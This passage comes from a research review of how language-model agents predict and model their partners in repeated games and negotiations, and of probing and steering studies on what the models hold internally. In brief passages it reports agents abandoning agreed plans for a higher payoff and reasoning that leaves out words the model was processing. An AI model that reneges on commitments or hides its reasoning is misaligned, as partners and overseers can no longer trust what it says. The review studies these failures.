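For the version published in 2025, Akata and colleagues also recruited 195 people to play both games. Some played with ordinary GPT-4 and others with a version that predicted their move before choosing its own. In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the predicting version and scored more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two sides cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores did not reliably change. People were more likely to mistake the predicting version for a human.

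### A partner that never changes

Riemer and colleagues used an even simpler partner, which played the same move in rock-paper-scissors for 100 rounds. Against it, a player that picks moves at random scores an average of 1 point per round less than the best response would. Llama-2 70B Chat, an open-weight model from 2023, predicted 92.1% of the partner's moves correctly but still scored 0.857 points per round below the best response. If it had always played the best response to its own predictions, the gap would have been 0.119. A simple learning program that keeps a table of past results had a gap of 0.083.

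The other models from that period had the same problem. Falcon 40B predicted 96.2% of moves correctly but lost 0.973 points per round. Mixtral 8x7B, the best of them, lost 0.542. Models typically chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This protects a player from an opponent who looks for patterns, but it wastes points against one who never changes.

Predicting the partner's move first, which had helped GPT-4, did not solve the problem. Mixtral's loss was 0.643 when its prompt included predictions that were 92% accurate, no improvement on 0.542. The researchers then told Llama-3 70B, a 2024 model, the move its partner was about to make. The table shows the points lost per round in three games against partners that always made the same move.

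| What Llama-3 70B was given | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 0.21 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
| Three examples of ideal reasoning | 0.12 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Its own prediction | 0.26 | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| The partner's actual move | 0.24 | 1.34 | 0.84 |
| The actual move and a reminder to maximise its reward | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
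| *The table-based program, for comparison* | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

An agent that knows its partner's move could avoid any loss, but Llama-3 did worse than a program that started out knowing neither the payoffs nor the partner. The payoff rules seem to be part of the problem. Deleting them from the last Llama-3 prompt reduced the loss from 0.15 to 0.10 in rock-paper-scissors and from 0.77 to 0.24 in the prisoner's dilemma.

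A small reasoning model from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, showed the opposite pattern. Against the fixed partner in rock-paper-scissors, it lost only 0.074 points per round, although it predicted just 64% of the moves correctly when asked. Against partners that react in a way similar to tit-for-tat, its results varied by game. It did very well in Battle of the Sexes but lost 0.906 points per round in rock-paper-scissors and 4.789 in the prisoner's dilemma, where it had correctly predicted 89% of the partner's moves. Two players can predict each other perfectly and still be stuck in mutual defection. A correct forecast of the next move is less useful with a partner that reacts, because the agent also has to work out how its own choice will affect later moves.

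### Do newer models still have the problem?

In simple games, the strongest models have largely overcome the failure to act on correct predictions. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested models from 2025 in a game between an employee and an employer. In each of 150 rounds, the employee decides whether to work or shirk, and the employer decides whether to inspect. The LLM played the employee against a program that adapted to what the employee seemed to expect. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round without any special prompt, about as much as people did. It did better than people at rock-paper-scissors when both played against programs of varying sophistication.

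The other models needed to predict first, and the results are odd.

| Model | Points, ordinary prompt | Points, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |

Sohail and colleagues attribute the higher scores after predict-first prompting to better reasoning about the opponent. That may be right for GPT-4.1, but Gemini earned much more even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Players that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more in this game, so the prediction step may have helped partly by breaking a repetitive pattern that the employer could exploit. A higher score is therefore not enough to show that the agent acted on its prediction.

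Two other studies support the view that the gap has narrowed. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) searched automatically for short programs that reproduce how people and LLMs play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The programs that matched frontier LLMs kept much larger models of the opponent than those that matched people. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini mostly acted well on its beliefs in games with two possible actions, but the gap reopened in games with three, and real negotiations have far more.

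### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The two agents had to settle ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each had its own private weights for them. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of what mattered to the other side. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

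| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller information about the buyer helped the buyer. The seller's score fell by less than twice the standard error, so the drop may be due to chance, but the seller showed no sign of the expected gain. The result was similar with DeepSeek-R1, where informing the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016.

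The agents had noticed the list. Before the first offer in one negotiation, an informed buyer noted in its reasoning that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, and cared little about the trade-in. By the middle of the negotiations, more than about 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller were correct. The buyers did not have to infer these priorities from the seller's behaviour, though, so this tests whether agents keep using information they have read.

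Agents that predicted their partners correctly still did not trade concessions well. A good negotiator gives up something the other side values in return for something they want more. Cosentino and colleagues found that, on average, offers that moved towards the other side's wishes did not also improve the agent's own top priorities. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior ended up with a price within $1,000 of that of sellers who got their way. The final price mostly followed the first figure anyone mentioned and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

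The researchers also had both agents fill in a plan before each offer, naming one thing to give and one to ask for. Deals became no more efficient, and the failure rate in fully informed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. Each plan made sense on its own, but the plans did not fit together. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

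The prompts may explain some of the sellers' softness. Both sides' prompts described making a deal as important and, in later turns, instructed them to converge. But informed agents' prompts also instructed them to use the other side's top priorities as leverage and never to concede anything without getting something in return. The sellers followed the instructions about reaching a deal more readily than those about bargaining hard.

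Agents can get good deals in other settings. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that includes 167 human negotiations from a business school, reports that frontier agents perform at the level of MBA students. But such scores don't show whether the agents used what they knew about the other side.

### Knowing whom to trust

Agents in the car sale ignored advice on how to use their information, but agents in another negotiation needed it. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each project had five issues to settle, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each project, the agents rated how much they trusted the others, and they carried only those ratings into the next project.

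The honest agents were good at spotting the saboteur. By the fifth project, they trusted it less than they trusted any other agent in at least 82.5% of their assessments. Yet agents that saw only their ratings did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without ratings. Every project had a deal that all four honest agents could accept and could pass without the saboteur's vote.

Sarker and colleagues then gave the same ratings to agents whose prompts explained how to use them in proposals and votes. This tested the effect of using the ratings differently while keeping the agents' beliefs fixed. With Grok-4.1-Fast, in groups with one hard bargainer among the honest agents, the agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had formed their ratings. The largest rise was from 35.5% to 66.0%. With two hard bargainers, the rises were only 3.5 to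 8 points and could have been due to chance.

The advice alone accounts for some of the improvement. Agents that received it with random trust scores reached 55.5% agreement in the easier setting, and those given identical scores for everyone reached 49%. Agents with the real ratings reached between 61.5% and 66%. So the ratings helped, but by less than the headline improvement of 30.5 points.

Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate ratings, but advice on how to use them changed its agreement rate by no more than 4 points in either direction. Gemini may already have been using its ratings as well as it could, or it may have needed different advice.

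### From information to a joint plan

The agents in the car sale wanted different things, but two agents can also fail when both would gain from a joint plan. *When Plans Collide*, a 2026 conference paper, divides joint planning into three stages, following the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared intention. The agents have to learn what they need to know about each other, commit to a single plan, and carry out their parts. The paper reports failures at every stage. Agents disclose too little, settle on proposals made before anyone has the facts, and abandon plans they have agreed on.

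In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) study a game of this kind. Two agents share a stock of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need particular amounts. Each can send up to five messages before both order resources at the same time. If their orders exceed the stock, neither earns anything. The researchers ran 720 four-round games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, using only problems that every model could solve alone when it had all the facts.

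In rounds where the two agents' interests conflicted most, exchanging messages raised pairs' earnings from 18% to 63% of the best possible joint reward. But pairs reached the best joint outcome in only a third of those rounds, and in only 70% of rounds where their goals were fully compatible.

To find out how much of this came from not knowing the partner's projects, the researchers showed both agents everything in advance, using pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

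| | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with mistaken beliefs about the partner | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds where an agent abandoned an agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Improvable plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Share of the best possible joint reward | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint outcome | 52.9% | 50.0% |

The mistaken beliefs almost disappeared, and the pairs earned somewhat more, but they did not find the best plan any more often. They settled early on a workable plan and stuck to it. The first two rows depend on an LLM's reading of the transcripts, which agreed only moderately with human readers, but a fall from 37.5% to 1% is too large for errors in that reading to explain.

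Information therefore mattered most at the first stage, and the later failures had other causes. Some agents proposed a split, then worked out a new one when it was time to order, as if the conversation hadn't happened. Others got their partner to agree to a plan, then switched to an order that had a higher payoff for them. *CooperBench* (2026) found similar lapses in pairs of coding agents, which broke commitments even when they had communicated well. The pairs' success rate was 30% lower than when one agent did both tasks.

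Agents can also miss information they could use without giving anything up. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of negotiating agents reached a deal 96% of the time. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but 77% of the deals didn't include it.

### Why doesn't the prediction change the action?

Agents may fail to act on a prediction because they make one only when asked, but this doesn't explain every case. The explanation fits GPT-4 in Battle of the Sexes, where asking for a prediction was enough to change its play. The gap between DeepSeek-R1-Distill's answers and actions also suggests that a model's answer can be a poor guide to what produced its move. But Llama-3 had its partner's actual move in the prompt, and Sarker and colleagues' agents had their trust ratings. These agents didn't need to come up with a prediction on their own, and they still did not use the information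 well.

A model may instead miscalculate the best response. Llama-3's trouble with payoff rules and GPT-5.4 mini's difficulty with a third action both suggest this. In Sarker and colleagues' transcripts, some honest agents correctly predicted that the saboteur would vote no, but they concluded that the proposal was bound to fail and voted no as well. They had lost track of the rule that four votes were enough. Miscalculation is a less convincing explanation of the abandoned agreements in the resource game, because the models could solve those problems alone.

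The remaining possibility, that a default policy overrides the prediction, has the widest support. GPT-4 kept to its favourite option, the Llama-2 models mixed their moves evenly, and sellers accommodated buyers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-mini bargained similarly across scenarios. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that the model tends to defect when it is unsure of its opponent, so identifying the opponent matters most when the right answer is to cooperate. Such a default is effectively an interaction template. But GPT-4 didn't always follow its default. When its partner chose F in every round, it gave up its own favourite in six rounds out of ten.

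These explanations are compatible, and different ones probably apply to different models. A tester could separate them by first telling the agent its partner's next move, then also telling it what each action would earn against that move. An agent that improves after the first step was either not predicting the move or not using its prediction. One that improves only after the second was miscalculating what each action would earn. One that still chooses the worse action after both is following its default. Riemer and colleagues tried the first step with Llama-3, but nobody seems to have tried both on a current model.

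## What do a model's internal states show about its partner?

An agent's moves alone often don't show whether it failed to predict its partner or failed to use its prediction. With open-weight models, researchers can examine the network's internal activations as it chooses a move, and change them to see whether the move changes.

### Three ways to look inside

An LLM processes text in a series of layers. For each word or piece of a word, every layer updates a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The model computes its next word from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so anything that affects its choice of action has to reach that state.

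A linear probe is a simple formula for reading information from a hidden state. Researchers run the model on many games in which they know how the opponent plays, then find the weights that best predict that behavior from the hidden state. If the formula also works on new games, the hidden state contains the information. In steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, such as one that a probe associates with an opponent who usually plays A, and check whether the model's choice changes.

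Sentence removal is used on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers delete one sentence of this reasoning and measure how much the model's predictions of the later text change.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what probing and steering results can support. A successful probe shows only an association. The model may never use the information the probe finds, and something in an earlier layer may affect both the hidden state and the choice. Steering can show that changing the hidden state alters behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the model normally makes its choice this way or that the effect will carry over to other prompts.

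Another problem with removing sentences is that a model may restate the deleted point a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that artificial edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions. They recommend having the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning many times and comparing the results.

### A record the model holds but may not use

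Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, give an example of the difference between holding information and using it. They showed Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, records of a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent had either always cooperated or always defected. A probe of the model's internal states distinguished the two records perfectly at every layer. This was easy because the records had nothing in common, but it shows that information about the opponent's behaviour was present throughout the network.

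The researchers then switched off the five attention heads that focused most on the opponent's past moves. (Attention heads are the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier text.) Switching them off changed the probability of cooperation by only 0.041 on prompts where both players had always defected. Fixing one component of the hidden state at different values had a much larger effect, with the probability ranging from 0 to 0.925.

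Other heads may still have used the record. The record was also of little use, because defecting earns more in each round of a prisoner's dilemma whatever the opponent does. A better test would use a game in which the best action differs between the two records.

A strong effect can also be hard to interpret. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small models exchange a message before each round. They found a component of the hidden state that separated messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones, and removed it whenever the model chose an action in the prisoner's dilemma. When they did this in one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the model switched actions in 70% of rounds, up from 6%. But the two kinds of message also favoured different actions, so the component could represent either the message or just the action. The researchers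 also did not remove a random component during play for comparison.

### Internal and stated estimates

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu, is the most thorough study of what a model's hidden states contain about its opponent. It used three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They played three kinds of game:

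- Repeated games with two actions and random payoffs, against an opponent that chose between the actions with fixed probabilities.
- A simplified poker game, in which each of three players holds one card from a deck of 20.
- The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to a secret word and try to identify the one player who doesn't know it.

The researchers trained probes on the hidden state just before the model chose its action, and also asked the model the same questions in words. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers in four of five tasks, including estimating how often the opponent played each action and guessing a poker opponent's card. The exception was identifying the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder, untrained readout.

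Sobotka and colleagues call the decoded estimates internal beliefs, but they do not assume that the model acts on them. The comparison also favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of games labelled with the right answers. The model answered without such training, so some of the difference may come from the probes' training.

### Did the model work it out, or did the probe?

A probe might also do the inference itself. The hidden state holds a record of the opponent's moves, so a probe could add them up to estimate how often the opponent plays A, even if the model never made that estimate.

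To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple formula on the raw facts of the game: past actions and payoffs, the payoff table, the round number and, where relevant, descriptions of the possible opponents. For the opponent's action frequencies, the formula did nearly as well as the probe for Llama 3.1 70B, so this part of the "internal belief" may be little more than a stored tally.

The result was different for the opponent's type. The prompt described two possible opponents, and the model had to work out which one it faced. In one example, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%. An opponent that has played A in seven rounds out of ten is probably the second type, but if the two descriptions were swapped, it would probably be the first. A formula that only adds up weighted facts can't identify the type, because the meaning of each move depends on the descriptions.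 The raw-history formula performed at chance, while the internal probe did much better. This is good evidence that the model had compared the opponent's record with the two descriptions.

With the larger models, probes identified the partner's type correctly more than 75% of the time when each type had a single strategy, but less than 65% of the time when each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so the original probe's simple formula was not the only reason for it.

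### Estimates that drift

A good partner model also has to change by the right amount after each move. Under Bayes' rule, the log odds between two types should change by

ln(probability that type 2 makes this move / probability that type 1 makes this move)

With the two opponents above, seeing A should shift the log odds by ln(0.63/0.28), or 0.81, towards the second type, and seeing B should shift them by 0.67 towards the first. Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely the changes in the decoded estimates matched these figures.

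Early in the repeated games, Llama's estimates changed in the right direction and by about the right amount, but later they changed too little. By round 10, the correlation between these changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. In the other two games, this happened by the third turn. The models' stated beliefs also became less consistent with Bayes' rule. The stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose hidden states are not public, deteriorated more slowly.

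Underreacting late in a game does little harm against an opponent that never changes its strategy, because the early rounds have usually shown which type it is. It would matter more if the opponent changed its strategy.

The models also seem to represent some of the opponent's past moves more clearly than others. In round 15, a probe learned to read the first and most recent moves from Llama's hidden state much faster than those in between. But a move that is easier to decode doesn't necessarily have more influence on the next action.

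### From the estimate to the action

The researchers next used the probes' weights to steer the models towards representing a different opponent. They compared the steered choices with those the model made when it actually faced that kind of opponent. In the repeated games, steering brought the model's choices closer to those in about 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, steering did no better than chance.

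Weak steering has at least two explanations. The model may make little use of its estimate of the partner, or it may use a richer estimate that the probe only partly captures. In both cases the agent fails to use available information, as Sobotka and colleagues argue, but the cases differ on whether a partner model guides the agent's play.

In their other test, without steering, they calculated what the model would have earned in each of 1,000 repeated games by playing the best response to its own decoded estimate. This would have raised its expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's choices captured only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and acting on the decoded estimate would have recovered 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

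This shows that the models played much worse than the information in their hidden states allowed. It is weaker evidence that they formed a partner model and ignored it, for two reasons. First, the calculation used the opponent's action frequencies, the only quantity that the raw-history formula estimated almost as well as the probe did, so a model that stored the moves without summarising them could produce the same result.

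The second reason is that many of these games did not require an estimate. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so each action was equally likely to be the better reply if the opponent played A, and likewise if it played B. In half of such games, the same action is the better reply to both, and the agent can choose it without knowing anything about its opponent. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, the agent gets 9.6 or 7.9 for playing B and 4.2 or 4.4 for playing A, depending on what the opponent does. If best responses improved payoffs in 95% of games, they must have done so in most of these too, where the model only had to compare payoffs.

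A preference for the letter A explains some of the errors. The model often chose A with a probability above 90% when A was the best response, but its probability of choosing B when B was best was lower and varied widely. It still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

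Models can also play well without a readable estimate of the opponent's type. In one version, the two types differed only in their payoffs, and the model had to work out how each would play. Probes were least accurate here, yet Llama chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it responded directly to the opponent's past moves. If so, a probe's failure to detect the type would be poor evidence that the agent was ignoring its partner.

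Closed models could be tested only through their stated beliefs. Acting on those beliefs would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games.

### Following an estimate through written reasoning

The models in those repeated games had to reply with a single letter. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat Tirapongprasert, Rajarshi Das and Parijat Dube instead studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers. It played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each, with 50 games against each of five opponents. One opponent always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The other two played tit-for-tat and grim trigger, a strategy that defects in every round after the other player first defects.

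The researchers gave the model the ten most recent rounds and split its reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they stopped the text, asked in multiple-choice form which of the five opponents it was playing and whether it would cooperate or defect, and recorded the probability of each answer. The table shows how often the model identified the opponent correctly and how much probability it gave to the best action, before and after its reasoning.

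| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Best action, before | Best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The belief about the opponent tended to settle before the action. It reached its final value at a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning against the constant defector, 40% against the constant cooperator, and 88% against tit-for-tat. The action typically settled at 98%. Changes in the belief predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse, though the difference was small for the opponents that were hard to identify.

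In one round against the constant cooperator, the model went back and forth until it concluded that the opponent had cooperated regardless of what the model chose. Within about five sentences, it had switched to defection. Deleting an earlier sentence about the opponent's steady cooperation changed the model's predictions for later sentences, including some in which it settled on this belief. This supports the idea that the written reasoning helped form the belief. But the researchers left the rest of the text unchanged, so they did not find out what the model would have written or chosen without that sentence.

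The model can play well without identifying its opponent. It identified the random opponent only 26% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing, but gave 87% probability to defection, the best action. Defection is best against an opponent that ignores the model's moves, and it is also what this model tended to choose when unsure.

### The tit-for-tat failures

Tit-for-tat is a better test because the best response is to keep cooperating. Here the model did worse after reasoning than before. In 94.6% of the rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent, it had held the right answer earlier. In one case, the model was almost certain for about 17 sentences that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat. It then reread one of its own earlier defections, changed its mind within a few sentences and leaned towards defecting.

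Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe these as correct beliefs that the model retracted, but some probably did not reflect a real belief. The model favoured tit-for-tat in about half of all rounds before it had started reasoning, and its answers could swing sharply from one sentence to the next. With dozens of readings per round and only five options, many rounds would include the right answer by luck. It would help to know how often rounds that ended with the right answer had shown a wrong one earlier.

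The model also couldn't always identify its opponent's type from the history. If all ten visible rounds show mutual defection, the opponent could be tit-for-tat, a triggered grim trigger or a constant defector. The agent can test for tit-for-tat by cooperating once. The prompt gave each round a 70% chance of leading to another, so defecting for the rest of the game yields an expected 1/0.3, or about 3.3 points. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating from now on yields nothing this round and 3 points in each later one, for an expected total of 0.7 × 3/0.3 = 7 points. If it doesn't, cooperating once loses 1 point. Trying is therefore worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 1/(1 + 3.7), or about 21%. An agent that acts only on the most likely type would keep defecting if that type weren't tit-for-tat, even when the chance of tit-for-tat was above this threshold.

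Cooperation was more common in rounds where the model recognised tit-for-tat. That belief may have caused the cooperation, but the history of earlier moves could have caused both. A history full of mutual cooperation makes tit-for-tat more plausible than constant defection, and it would also lead a model that copies recent moves to cooperate. Comparing rounds with identical histories in which the model reached different conclusions about its opponent would separate the two explanations.

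### Thoughts that stay unwritten

The researchers also used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words each layer is making more likely. In one tit-for-tat round, "exploit" appeared in this readout 605 tokens before the model wrote it. Words such as "sucker" and "vulnerable" appeared in the readout in many rounds but never in the text. The written reasoning therefore leaves out some of what the model was processing.

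Five of the seven word groups the researchers tracked in this hidden vocabulary rose and fell in much the same way against every opponent. However, words about exploitation were least common against the constant defector, and words about punishment were less common against the two constant opponents than against the other three. The researchers did not test whether removing any of these concepts would change the model's choices, so the concepts' role in those choices is unknown.

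### Why the two studies give different pictures

Sobotka and colleagues found a weak link between belief and action, while Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe the two as closely linked, probably because the DeepSeek model wrote its conclusion down before acting on it. Sobotka and colleagues' own results fit this explanation, since estimates in the prompt affected their models' choices much more than estimates in the hidden state. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered, also showed little preference for particular letters.

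The games differed as well. In a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs, a model can learn from its training texts to defect against a constant cooperator and cooperate with tit-for-tat. When the payoffs are random and change every game, it has to calculate the best response each time. A model could estimate its partner's behavior equally well in both settings but use those estimates much better when the payoffs are fixed.

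The studies also measured different links. Sobotka and colleagues changed the hidden state and checked whether the action changed, whereas the other study mainly tracked two sets of answers through the same text. The second method tends to show a closer connection, because anything in the text that affects both sets of answers contributes to it.

Both studies do suggest that an estimate of the opponent usually forms before the choice of action. In Llama 3.1 70B, information about the opponent's type became much easier to read around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. Neither study proves that the action depends on the estimate.

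### Partner model or stock type?

All five opponents in the reasoning study are famous strategies that presumably appear in the model's training data. When the model identifies its opponent as tit-for-tat, it may just have recognised a familiar strategy with a standard response.

Sorting a partner into such a type still counts as modelling it under the definitions used here. But once the agent has chosen a label based on the partner's history, it may just follow an interaction template for "playing against tit-for-tat".

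The multiple-choice question makes it hard to know how far the model relied on these types, because the model had to choose one of five options even if it would have described the opponent differently. Researchers face a similar problem when they classify LLMs' strategies. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise four classic strategies and applied it to games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. They set aside the cases where the program was unsure, in case the LLMs were doing something new. Adding a "none of these" option to the multiple-choice question would likewise let the model answer without choosing a type that doesn't fit.

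Sobotka and colleagues' results are better evidence against pure recognition. Choosing A 28% of the time isn't a textbook strategy, and the prompt's two candidate descriptions of the opponent changed from game to game, so the model had to compare them with the record of play. But it only had to choose between the two. A harder test would use an opponent with an invented rule, such as punishing every second defection, and ask the model to predict the opponent's next moves without giving it any descriptions to choose from.

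The names of the actions can also trigger a stock response. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B always cooperated with copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer without reasoning. When the researchers hid the game's name and relabelled "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. The same models took some account of their partner, since they switched to defection against the smaller Llama, which defected almost every time. The reasoning study's prompts never named the game but did use the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

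### Small models and conflicting interests

The largest model studied internally has 72 billion parameters, and most of the steering and removal experiments used models far smaller than today's strongest. Stated beliefs from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that some of the weaknesses shrink with better models and written reasoning, but they can't show what happens inside the models.

The choice of games also limits what these findings show about coordination. Poker is purely competitive, and in the prisoner's dilemma each player gains by defecting. Agents that want the same outcome need different information about each other, such as which of two equally good options the partner will pick. They also don't have an action like defection that is safe against almost any partner.

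Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tested their steering direction in two games where players need to coordinate. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can settle for a hare alone. The direction that increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma made the model more likely to choose the hare, the option that doesn't rely on the partner. In Battle of the Sexes, moderate steering had no consistent effect. The direction therefore doesn't represent a general willingness to coordinate. In these experiments, the researchers did not look for an internal estimate of which option the partner would choose.

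## What happens when the partner does something unexpected?

Interaction templates tend to fail in the same sequence of steps. A feature of the task triggers the template, the agent starts to play its part, and the partner then does something that doesn't fit. The agent may carry on anyway, as the agent following a turn-taking script did in the restaurant game after its partner had settled on Fabio's. Or it may notice the unexpected move but misread it because it is still interpreting its partner through the template.

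In *The Collaboration Gap*, two copies of Grok 3 each had half of a maze's map and had to find a route together. One agent gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the other read them as (column, row). The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same in both systems, so the first messages seemed to agree. After that, the second agent applied descriptions of cells such as (1, 2) to the wrong place on its map. Hayler and colleagues' agents failed for a similar reason in Cat and Dog when they read the light in opposite ways.

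An agent with a good partner model can still fail when its partner does something new, so such a breakdown doesn't show that the agent lacked one. It may have had strong evidence that the partner was predictable, or nobody could have foreseen the change. Behavior that looks rigid may also be the best reply, as it was when GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner defected once.

### Why a good partner model can be slow to change

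Suppose an agent knows that its partner is one of two types. One type plays A 90% of the time, and the other plays B 90% of the time. The agent starts with even odds. Under Bayes' rule, each A multiplies the odds in favour of the A type by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each B divides them by 9. After ten As in a row, the odds are

9¹⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion to 1.

The partner now switches to B. If the agent assumes that partners never change, ten Bs bring the odds back to 9¹⁰/9¹⁰ = 1, and only the eleventh makes the B type more likely. Until then the agent behaves just like a script, even though it has tracked its partner the whole time.

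Now suppose the agent allows a 5% chance of a change of type before each round. If p is the probability that the partner is the A type, the agent replaces it before each new move with

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p).

After ten As, p is 99.3%. Allowing for a possible change in the partner lowers it to 94.4%, or odds of 16.9 to 1. The first B divides the odds by 9, to 1.9 to 1, so p falls to 65%. Allowing for a change again lowers p to 64%, or 1.8 to 1. The second B divides the odds by 9 again, to about 0.2 to 1, so p falls to 16%. Two Bs are enough to bring p below 50% because the agent is never more than 95% sure of its partner at the start of a round.

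This flexibility has a drawback. A partner that never changes still makes its untypical move 10% of the time, so it will make two in a row about once every 100 rounds. The flexible agent will then wrongly conclude that the partner has changed, while the stubborn one will barely react. Which agent does better depends on how often partners really change.

A tester can tell some of these agents apart by varying how long the partner behaves consistently before switching. The table shows how many rounds of the new behavior each agent needs to see before it changes what it expects or plays.

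| Agent | Switch after 3 consistent rounds | Switch after 10 consistent rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a script | Never adapts | Never adapts |
| Copies the partner's last move | 1 | 1 |
| Models the partner, assumes no change | 4 | 11 |
| Models the partner, allows a 5% chance of change | 2 | 2 |

If an agent takes longer to adjust to a change in its partner's behaviour when it has seen a longer record of the partner's past moves, it is using that record. A single stray move can distinguish an agent that copies its partner from one that models its partner flexibly, because only the copier reacts to it.

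### Opponents that switch strategy

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had an LLM play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that switched from one classic strategy to another partway through the game. The LLM took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover, while ten people recruited online took 5.4.

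Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the paper does not name the model. The LLM adapted faster than people according to the abstract and results, but more slowly according to the introduction. The paper also lists recovery times for opponents that never switched (2.1 rounds for the LLM and 3.2 for people), so it is unclear what "recovery time" measures. After the switch, the LLM cooperated on 66.8% of its moves. Cooperating earns at most 3 points and defecting at most 5, so the LLM could have averaged at most 3.66 points per round, but the paper lists 4.01. This is possible only if the two figures cover different rounds.

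When an opponent switched from cooperation to defection, the LLM's cooperation rate dropped by about 20% and then slowly rose again. Recovery seems to mean a return to the earlier level of cooperation, but cooperating with an opponent that now always defects only loses points. Regret, meaning the points lost relative to the best response to the new strategy, would be a better measure. Even then, a fast recovery would not be evidence of a partner model, since tit-for-tat responds to a switch within one round without modeling its partner.

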